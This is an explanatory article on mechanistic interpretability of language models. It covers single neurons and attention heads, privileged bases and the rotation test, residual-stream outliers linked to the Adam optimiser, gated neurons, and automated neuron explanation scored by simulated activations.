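# Interpreting neural networks one neuron or attention head at a time, and where the method fails

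## Neurons, heads and the idea of interpreting them one at a time

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, and between steps its internal state is a list of numbers. In a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, the list for a single word can have thousands of entries. Nobody chose what the entries mean, because training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers each step multiplies by, until the predictions are good, and the internal state takes whatever form makes them so.

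Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how the network computes with them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. The simplest way to start is to study one unit at a time. A researcher collects inputs on which the unit's value is high, writes a short description of what they share, and tests the description by experiment. In language models the units are usually neurons or attention heads, which are easiest to understand by following one word through a model.

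### One token through a transformer block

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like" as a test item. The grammatical continuation is "does", because "athlete" is singular, and the model must predict it at the last token, "like".

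The model first replaces "like" with a vector (a list of numbers), its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for every token position. The model then applies a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and each layer adds one vector to the sum. If r^(i) is the residual stream after block i, a^(i) the attention output and m^(i) the MLP output, then

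r^(i) = r^(i−1) + a^(i) + m^(i)

After the last block, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the model gets the agreement right, "does" scores higher than "do". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers take their input from it and add their results back, but the stream itself does no processing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

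The embedding of "like" contains no information about the athlete. Only attention can bring that information from another position. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. It then scores each position up to "like" by taking the dot product of the query at "like" with the key at that position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and these weights, A, are the head's attention pattern. The head forms a weighted sum of the values, z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. A head that puts a large weight on "athlete" can copy the fact that the subject is singular into the residual stream at "like". Elhage and colleagues point out that the layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, so it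 makes sense to examine one head by itself.

The MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It transforms the vector x that it receives at one position, in two lines of algebra:

h = σ(W_in x)
m = W_out h

The matrix W_in, the up projection, turns x into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately to give h. One common choice of σ, ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix W_out, the down projection, converts h into m, which has the length of the residual stream. Neuron i is the number h_i. Row i of W_in determines which inputs raise it, and it adds h_i times column i of W_out to the stream. The entries of m are not neurons, because each is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues note that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used m where they should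 arguably have used h.

Many recent models have a gated MLP, whose up projection has two parts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write the value of neuron i as σ(g_i)·u_i, where g_i and u_i are the products of x with row i of two different matrices. Such a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, so they count each neuron as two features, one per sign.

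### Why each number might have its own meaning

The numbers in a vector describe a point only relative to a basis, which is a choice of axes. On a map, "three kilometres east and four north" uses one basis. With axes running northeast and northwest, the same place would have two different numbers. The activation vector h has one axis per neuron by default, but any direction that combines many neurons could be the one that carries a meaning.

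The unit that carries meaning is usually called a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the plural number of a noun. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in activation space, so when several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. The definition is otherwise unsettled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah objects to calling any function of the input a feature, since "car or cat" would then qualify as much as "car". He also objects to counting only properties that people can put into words, since a network may use others. He finds it more satisfactory, though fuzzy, to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed.

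Olah's note also gives the clearest argument for wanting features and neurons to coincide. Trying out inputs will never explain a large network, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Someone who reverse engineers a compiled computer program has the same problem but often succeeds, because the program's memory is divided into variables with separate meanings. The instruction y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight between two neurons is likewise uninformative until the meanings of both neurons are known. If every neuron stood for one feature, interpreting a network would mean describing its neurons and their connections, a long but finite task.

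There is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Processors operate on bytes, so programs tend to keep related information within a byte rather than scatter it over random bits. Similarly, σ acts on the entries of h one at a time, which makes the neuron axes different from all other directions and encourages features to align with them. A set of axes that the architecture or training singles out in this way is a privileged basis. The residual stream lacks one in principle, because rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Word embeddings also lack one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a gender direction, found by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". There is no reason to expect this direction to coincide with any single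 axis. They reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, and they warn that such a basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron is interpretable but does not guarantee that it is.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in the image classifier Inception v1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined in *Zoom In*. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that raise the neuron's value, and the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic neurons undermine the argument that neurons can be read like variables. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them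 in effect governs 25 connections.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Inception v1 also has an example of this. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels underneath. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same spot in a picture, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and sharing neurons leaves more of them free for other uses.

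### Early studies of single units

Neuroscientists used a version of this method long before it was applied to artificial neural networks. For about a century, the dominant view in neuroscience was that one understands a nervous system through the responses of individual neurons. This view gained its standing through research on vision. Physiologists reported in 1959 that cells in the frog's retina detect small moving patches, and in 1962 that cells in the visual cortex detect edges.

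Researchers working on image classifiers adopted a similar procedure. For each unit, they looked for the images that produced its highest values and asked what those images had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied the same procedure to random combinations of units and got sets of images that looked just as coherent, which suggested to them that individual units were nothing special. They compared the sets by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, instead scored units against images labelled for objects, parts, textures and colours, and reached the opposite conclusion for the networks they tested. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported units in the later layers of an image classifier that seemed to represent a mixture of different images. The picture that best activated one of them merged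 a yellow dog with a bathtub.

Recurrent language models gave encouraging results at about the same time. These models read text one character or byte at a time and carried a state vector forward. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained such models on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. They found single cells that were active inside quotation marks, cells whose activation grew with the indentation of a block of code, and cells whose activation started high on each new line and decayed until the line ended. The quotation cell kept its value over passages of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

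The best-known case is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit tracked sentiment. Using a simple threshold on that unit alone, they classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held the unit's value at 1, the model generated favourable reviews, and when they held it at −1, it generated mostly complaints, with an occasional kind sentence. This is about as strong as evidence about a single unit gets, because it includes both a measurement and an intervention. But they found the unit by looking for units that mattered for labelled tasks such as sentiment classification. Finding a unit that matches a chosen concept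 doesn't show what an arbitrary one of the other 4,095 units does.

Olah and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from units to concepts, and spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons of Inception v1. For one family, the curve detectors, they gave seven separate lines of evidence, including a version of the detector whose weights they set by hand. They also traced how neurons build on one another, and used the word "circuit" for a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In later work on language models, "circuit" usually means the small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "does" over "do".

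In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended this approach to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, where they could explain individual attention heads in some detail. Their main finding was the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises the predicted probability that this token will come next. They had much less success with neurons, and found few that were individually interpretable. They wrote that the clearest way to make progress on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, would require such neurons.

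### Learned features, and the question they leave

The field's main response was to stop relying on the axes that come with the model and to learn new ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer vector f of feature activations, most of them zero:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here b_pre is an offset that the SAE subtracts first, W_enc has one row for each learned feature, b_enc shifts each feature's threshold, and g is a nonlinear function, traditionally ReLU. A decoder then approximates x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each active feature. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x closely while keeping few features active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this sparsity as typically the result of an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the activations. A variant called TopK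 instead keeps only the k largest activations. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer when someone traces a computation.

The formulas for f and h are closely similar, since both multiply a vector by a matrix and apply a nonlinear function to the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this similarity. They keep only the most active neurons at each token and set the others to zero, which makes the MLP itself a narrow transcoder that needs no extra training. A separately trained SAE or transcoder has many more features and explicit pressure towards sparsity, but it is a second model that only approximates the first.

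For several years most researchers thought the drawbacks were worth accepting, but results from 2026 have made that less certain. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also works directly with neurons, and cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalization across related patterns. The results for heads are less favourable. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) describes small transformers in which the correct computation was known in advance and consisted of independent parts, and finds that separate heads do not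 necessarily carry out the separate parts.

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on the inputs that activated them most, but clearly harder across their full range of activation. A description based only on the strongest activations can therefore be right about those and wrong about most of the other times the neuron is active. Such a description might still be enough for finding a neuron and using it to change the model's output, but of little use for ruling out that the neuron does anything else. The question is therefore for which models, units and purposes inspecting one unit at a time gives answers that are both true and sufficient.

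## Choosing which coordinates to inspect

A researcher can pick almost any number inside a network, collect the inputs on which it is highest, and find something they share. It helps to check first whether the number is meaningful or depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. To do this, the researcher rotates the axes and adjusts the network's existing weight matrices to compensate. If the result is a network of the same design that computes the same function, the architecture gives no reason to prefer the original axes, and a single coordinate is no better to inspect than a random direction.

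### The rotation test

Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I and multiplying by Q changes no vector's length. Replace the residual stream x with Qx everywhere. To compensate, multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right, and every matrix that writes to it by Q on the left. For an MLP layer this gives

W_in′ = W_in Qᵀ
W_out′ = Q W_out

The layer now receives Qx and computes W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, as before, so every neuron keeps its value. It writes Q W_out h = Qm, and the new sum is Qx + Qm = Q(x + m), which is the old sum in the new axes. Attention layers work the same way, since their query, key and value matrices read from the stream and W_O writes to it. Once the embeddings and the final matrix are transformed in the same way, the token scores are unchanged.

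This derivation leaves out normalisation. Transformers normalise the stream before a layer reads it, so the argument holds only if rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. That quantity depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). A learned scale for each coordinate usually follows, but this is a diagonal matrix that can be merged into the next reading matrix before the rotation. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a vector of ones.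 *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, merges this matrix into the neighbouring ones, which leaves only RMSNorm.

Shabalin and Piotrowski note that Gemma 3 applies a further normalisation after the MLP. Its scale acts just before the result enters the residual stream, with no later matrix to absorb it, so rotating such a model exactly would need an extra matrix.

The same approach fails on the MLP's hidden activations because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

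Using a different matrix after ReLU would not fix the problem either. ReLU sends the input (0, −1) to (0, 0). If the input is rotated first, it becomes (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU sends to (0.71, 0). No matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0.71, 0).

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices A pass through a nonlinearity σ, meaning that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for some invertible B and every x. If σ is the identity, any invertible A works. For the sigmoid function, A can only reorder the neurons, and for ReLU it can reorder them and rescale each by a positive factor. They also proved that the matrices allowed by ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself, so ReLU itself distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. To test this in practice, they transformed one layer of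 a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did.

### Applying it to each part of a transformer

The table gives the result of the test for each set of numbers that a researcher might inspect.

| Numbers | Changes that the weights can absorb | Privileged by the architecture? |
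|---|---|---|
| MLP activations h, with ReLU | reordering, positive rescaling | yes |
| MLP output m | any rotation, shared with the stream | no |
| Residual stream | any rotation | no |
| Attention heads, taken whole | reordering | yes |
| Queries and keys inside a head | any invertible change, without rotary encoding | no |
| Values inside a head | any invertible change | no |

Arora and colleagues found circuits roughly a hundred times smaller using h than using m.

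Attention heads are real divisions of a layer because the softmax is applied to each head's scores separately. Mixing the queries of two heads would change both attention patterns, and no later matrix could undo the change. Heads are therefore reasonable units to examine, although a single head may have more than one function.

Inside an attention head, the coordinate axes are mostly arbitrary. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product q·k, which stays the same if both vectors are rotated in the same way. The value vectors pass through only a weighted sum and then the linear map W_O, which can undo any invertible linear change to them, so it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of a value vector means.

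Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, limits which changes of axes for queries and keys leave a head's scores the same. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A change of axes now preserves the scores only if applying it before these rotations gives the same result as applying it after them. This rules out mixing different pairs but still allows rotation within a pair. It therefore makes sense to ask what a fast-rotating or slow-rotating pair contributes to the scores, but not what one of its two coordinates contributes. Rotary encoding is not applied to the values, so this limit does not affect them.

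### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream took values up to 20 times as large as any other. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates should look much alike, because a large feature should spread over all d of them, with about 1/√d of its size in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in the stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

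A cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d coordinates x_i of one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (x_i − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x_i − μ)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescale the result. If features have random directions, a token's vector is a sum of such draws, so its coordinates should also look normal. An average kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates that some axes are special, though a value of 3 would not prove that none are. The trained model's token vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

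LayerNorm was an obvious candidate for the cause of the heavy tails, since it is the only step in a standard transformer's forward pass that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses a single scale for all coordinates. The model trained just as well, and the tails were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding error was another possible explanation. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, they rotated the weights of a finished model, and the loss changed less than it does between two random seeds. They also trained models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3, but the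 heavy tails reappeared in the axes in which the layers computed. The tails almost vanished when each layer had a different rotation. The outliers thus seem to arise only when many layers compute in the same axes, and the model can perform well without them.

This left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Rotating the weight space rotates the gradient with it, so training follows the same path in the new axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the short proof. Unlike SGD, Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients.

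Adam's first step moves all weights by about the same amount. Ignoring the sign and the learning rate, a gradient of (3, 0.1) gives a step of (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19). The step is again (1, 1), but in the original axes this is (1.41, 0), so the path depends on the axes. Maes and colleagues found that GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained 16% more slowly when Adam worked in randomly rotated axes, so Adam gets some benefit from the ordinary ones.

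Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that Adam caused the outliers, but they had only ruled out other causes. A follow-up tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, whose updates don't depend on how the coordinates are rotated. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 and clear outliers appeared. With SGD, it stayed near zero throughout. The SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why the test used such a small model. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in the small model, and it fits the earlier results at 200 million parameters. How Adam's scaling produces them is still unclear.

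The residual stream therefore has a privileged basis in practice, though not by design. But its outlier coordinates may not be worth interpreting. Kurtosis measures size, and a coordinate can be large without carrying any information. Suppose that one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 on every token and the rest are standard normal noise. The kurtosis is then about 74, but the large coordinate carries no information about the text because it never changes. A coordinate that does vary could still be a sum of contributions from many features. Engineers generally treat outliers as a nuisance because they make it hard to store activations at low precision. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove outliers without changing the output.

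### The two halves of a gated neuron

MLP activations are the natural place to start, but in recent models a single neuron is not quite the right unit because its activation can take either sign. These models use gated neurons, whose activation is a_i = σ(g_i)u_i, where σ is a smooth variant of ReLU, and g_i and u_i are the dot products of the MLP's input with row i of the gate projection W_gate and row i of the up projection W_up. When g_i is large, the sign of u_i determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it.

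A neuron's strongest positive and negative activations can occur on largely unrelated inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest activations, around 2.8, occur on code with comparison and minus signs and on a passage about subtraction as the addition of a negative number. Its most negative activation, −4.53, occurs on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817". Someone who looked only at the top activations would describe it as a neuron for negation and polarity, and would miss the inputs it responds to most strongly.

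There is also no reason to prefer the positive half, because which half is positive is an arbitrary result of training. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up-projection row and its output vector leaves its effect on the model unchanged.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who count the halves as separate features, derive an input direction for each. When g_i is large, σ(g_i) ≈ g_i, so the activation is roughly the product g_i u_i. Dropping the index,

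gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

The product is large and positive when x has a large component along W_up + W_gate, and large and negative when x has a large negative component along W_up − W_gate (negative because g must be positive). They call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders. Their own derivation uses the gradient of a with respect to x, which is approximately uW_gate + gW_up. This gradient lies along one of the encoders when u and g are of similar size, and tilts towards W_gate when u is much larger than g.

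For 300 neurons in three layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient at high activations roughly matched the prediction. The paper also reports that a neuron's two encoders are approximately perpendicular. Their dot product is |W_up|² − |W_gate|², so this depends on whether the neuron's rows of W_up and W_gate have similar lengths. The paper instead attributes it to the two rows being approximately perpendicular.

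The approximation is weakest at low activations. The usual gate functions, unlike ReLU, are slightly negative for slightly negative inputs. When a neuron's gate is weakly negative, its activation has the opposite sign to u, so its positive half can include weak activations that come from a negative u, unlike the strong ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that negative gate inputs were uncommon among the high activations they studied, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which the negative part of the gate function clearly matters.

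### Comparing neurons with random directions

We can infer from the architecture only where a meaningful coordinate is likely. Researchers have compared trained neurons with other directions to test whether neurons are better units of analysis.

Szegedy and colleagues found random directions as coherent as neurons in a network for handwritten digits and in the image classifier AlexNet. Their test is weak because a trained layer places similar images near one another, so the top images along almost any direction will share something. A fair comparison needs a score that distinguishes a specific concept from a vague resemblance.

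Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units match human concepts better than random combinations of units do. They marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how well the marked area overlapped with the pixels that people had labelled as, for example, "lamp". The unit counted as a detector if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated layer contains the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation, but it matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. The score depends on which concepts people had labelled, and 4% is a lenient threshold. Both limitations apply equally to the rotated layer, though, so this test is much better evidence than a comparison by eye.

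To test whether the nonlinearity was responsible, Godfrey and colleagues applied the same score to three image classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as before. In a ResNet-50 they trained without that final ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the number. The two networks without a nonlinearity there had far fewer interpretable units in any basis. These results match the rotation test's prediction, and they suggest that findings about neurons may not apply to coordinates that no elementwise function acts on.

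In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) moved the privileged axes. He trained small autoencoders on images of digits and objects, using activation functions built to have preferred directions other than the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 preferred directions. To find where activations clustered, he swept a narrow cone through the plane containing two axes and counted the activation vectors inside it. If activations cluster near the axes, the count peaks as the cone passes each one. After training, activations clustered around the new directions and not around the neuron axes. This is strong evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks trained on simple images. However, many of the planes showed almost no clustering, and clustering around a direction does not show that the direction has a meaning.

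For language models, the closest thing to a direct measurement comes from transcoders, which can learn any direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder feature as aligned if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same half-neuron. Chance can't explain matches this close, because if the encoders of Gemma 3 4B's 20,480 half-neurons per layer were spread evenly over the 2,560 dimensions, a random direction's best match would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Two thirds of the way through the model, aligned features made up 8.9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 63.8% of its activations. Early layers had hardly any aligned features, although the architecture privileges the neuron axes there just as much.

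A privileged basis allows features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it, as the polysemantic neuron 4e:55 shows. An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests how incomplete the alignment can be. They trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random seeds and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. If both networks had learned the same features and represented each with its own neuron, reordering and rescaling the neurons at the join would be enough to preserve accuracy. Reordering and rescaling came within 10% of the original accuracy at all layers but one, while an unrestricted linear map recovered nearly all of it. The two networks had learned much the same information but distributed it differently across their neurons.

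## Describing what one neuron responds to

To describe a neuron in a language model, a researcher usually runs a large sample of text through the model, records the neuron's value on every token, and reads the passages where the value is highest, along with some where it is lower. The researcher then proposes a description and looks at the neuron's output weights to see which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Since 2023, language models have done much of this work, which makes it practical to describe every neuron in a model.

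### Collecting examples

The text sample limits which neuron responses researchers can find. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. The study used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, or 3.84 million tokens, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). A phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in such a sample. If a neuron responded mainly to that phrase, its top examples would probably show something else that activates it weakly.

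The kind of text also matters. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B using both web pages and real conversations between people and chatbots. Web pages alone would contain few examples for some neurons, such as one that responds to the end of a user's request. They also put the opening of a standard chat before each web passage, so that the model processed the passage as a user's message.

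Context length matters because a neuron's value can depend on any earlier token in the excerpt, but on nothing before the excerpt begins. Suppose a neuron responds to the second mention of a person whom the text introduced a page earlier. In 64-token excerpts, it would seem to respond to names in general, or not to respond at all. SASC gives the model even less context, because it runs short phrases through the model on their own. In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that SASC's results depend heavily on phrase length, and that longer phrases take more computing time.

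The next step is to rank the excerpts, usually by the highest value the neuron reaches on any one token. Gated neurons can take either sign, so Choi and colleagues kept separate lists for the most positive and the most negative values. They found that the two lists were often related, unlike those of the subtraction neuron described earlier. One neuron was most negative on passages about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its most positive examples included "east coast", "eastern sierra" and a January timestamp with the offset of US Eastern time. The eastern Sierra is in California, so the positive half seems to respond to the word "eastern" as well as to the region, and "places in the eastern United States" would describe it poorly.

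Top examples cover very little of what a neuron does. Bills and colleagues used the top five of 60,000 excerpts for each neuron according to Lee and colleagues, or the top 20 of 50,000 according to Atkinson and Feucht. By either account, each explanation rests on fewer than one excerpt in 2,000. Adding random excerpts helps less than one might expect, because most neurons are rarely active and a random excerpt usually shows values near zero. A better approach is to divide the neuron's activation range into bands and sample excerpts from each. OpenAI's dataset for GPT-2 XL allows this. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, it includes random samples from several quantiles as well as the top examples.

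Choi and colleagues used only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, and they acknowledge that the outputs people want to explain sometimes depend on lower activations. This is a serious gap, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are clearly harder to interpret across their full range of activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the same problem for learned features and proposes guidelines for writing descriptions that hold in a broader set of contexts.

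### Proposing a description and reading the output weights

A description has to be about the active token and the text before it, since the models discussed here cannot use later tokens to compute a neuron's value. It also has to be specific enough without being too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it predicts activity in many places where there is none, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't".

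Even a correct description of this kind covers only what activates the neuron, not what effect the neuron has. OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely to come next or help count sentences, and its top examples would look the same in both cases. One way to distinguish the two is to look at the neuron's output weights. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* summarises an older proposal that treats the MLP layer as a memory, whose input weights detect a pattern and whose output weights promote the tokens likely to follow it.

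Let w_out be the neuron's output vector (its column of W_out), and let U be the final matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The product

z = w_out U

has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the entry for "does" is 0.2 and the neuron's value is 3. Ignoring the final normalisation, the neuron then directly adds 0.6 to the score of "does". The highest entries of z show which tokens the neuron promotes and the lowest show which it suppresses. If the neuron's value is negative, the two lists swap roles.

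This calculation leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most useful late in the model, where the residual stream is closest to the final scores. For this reason, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* applies it at layers 18 and 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also finds that the kurtosis of z, the measure of heavy tails used earlier for the residual stream, is a rough guide to which neurons are readable. High kurtosis means that a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The paper tested this on neurons that earlier work had selected because each promoted a single concept. The median selected neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo 7B.

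Other work describes the output side from the model's behaviour on particular texts. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing groups of neurons, uses separate prompts for the input and output sides. For the input side, a language model receives text with the activating tokens marked. For the output side, it receives possible continuations, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neurons promote or suppress it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* removes a small group of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and records the three most likely next tokens before and after. A language model then writes the description from up to 100 such comparisons. These comparisons include effects that pass through later layers, which the output weights alone do not show.

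### GPT-4 as explainer and simulator

Bills and colleagues automated the input side with GPT-4, which served as both explainer and simulator. The explainer received a neuron's top excerpts, with the neuron's value beside each token, and wrote a short explanation. The simulator received only the explanation and a new text, and predicted the neuron's value on each token from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. For example, if the simulator gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, the predicted value is 6.

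The explanation's score is the correlation between the real values a_t and the simulated values s_t over all tokens t:

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the two averages. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "stop" after a negation and weakly to "stop" elsewhere. The test text is "Don't stop at the next stop", with "Don't" counted as one token. The table gives made-up values for two possible explanations.

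| Token | Real value | Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | Simulated from "'stop' after a negation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| next | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 3 | 6 | 0 |

For the broad explanation, both averages are 2, and r = 48/√(66 × 48) ≈ 0.85. For the narrower one, the simulated average is 1, and r = 42/√(66 × 30) ≈ 0.94. The narrower explanation is better and scores higher, but the broad one still scores well even though it predicts the same value for both occurrences of "stop". EleutherAI raises the same objection, that the score favours explanations that cover all the active tokens even when they also cover many inactive ones. The score also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every simulated value would not change it.

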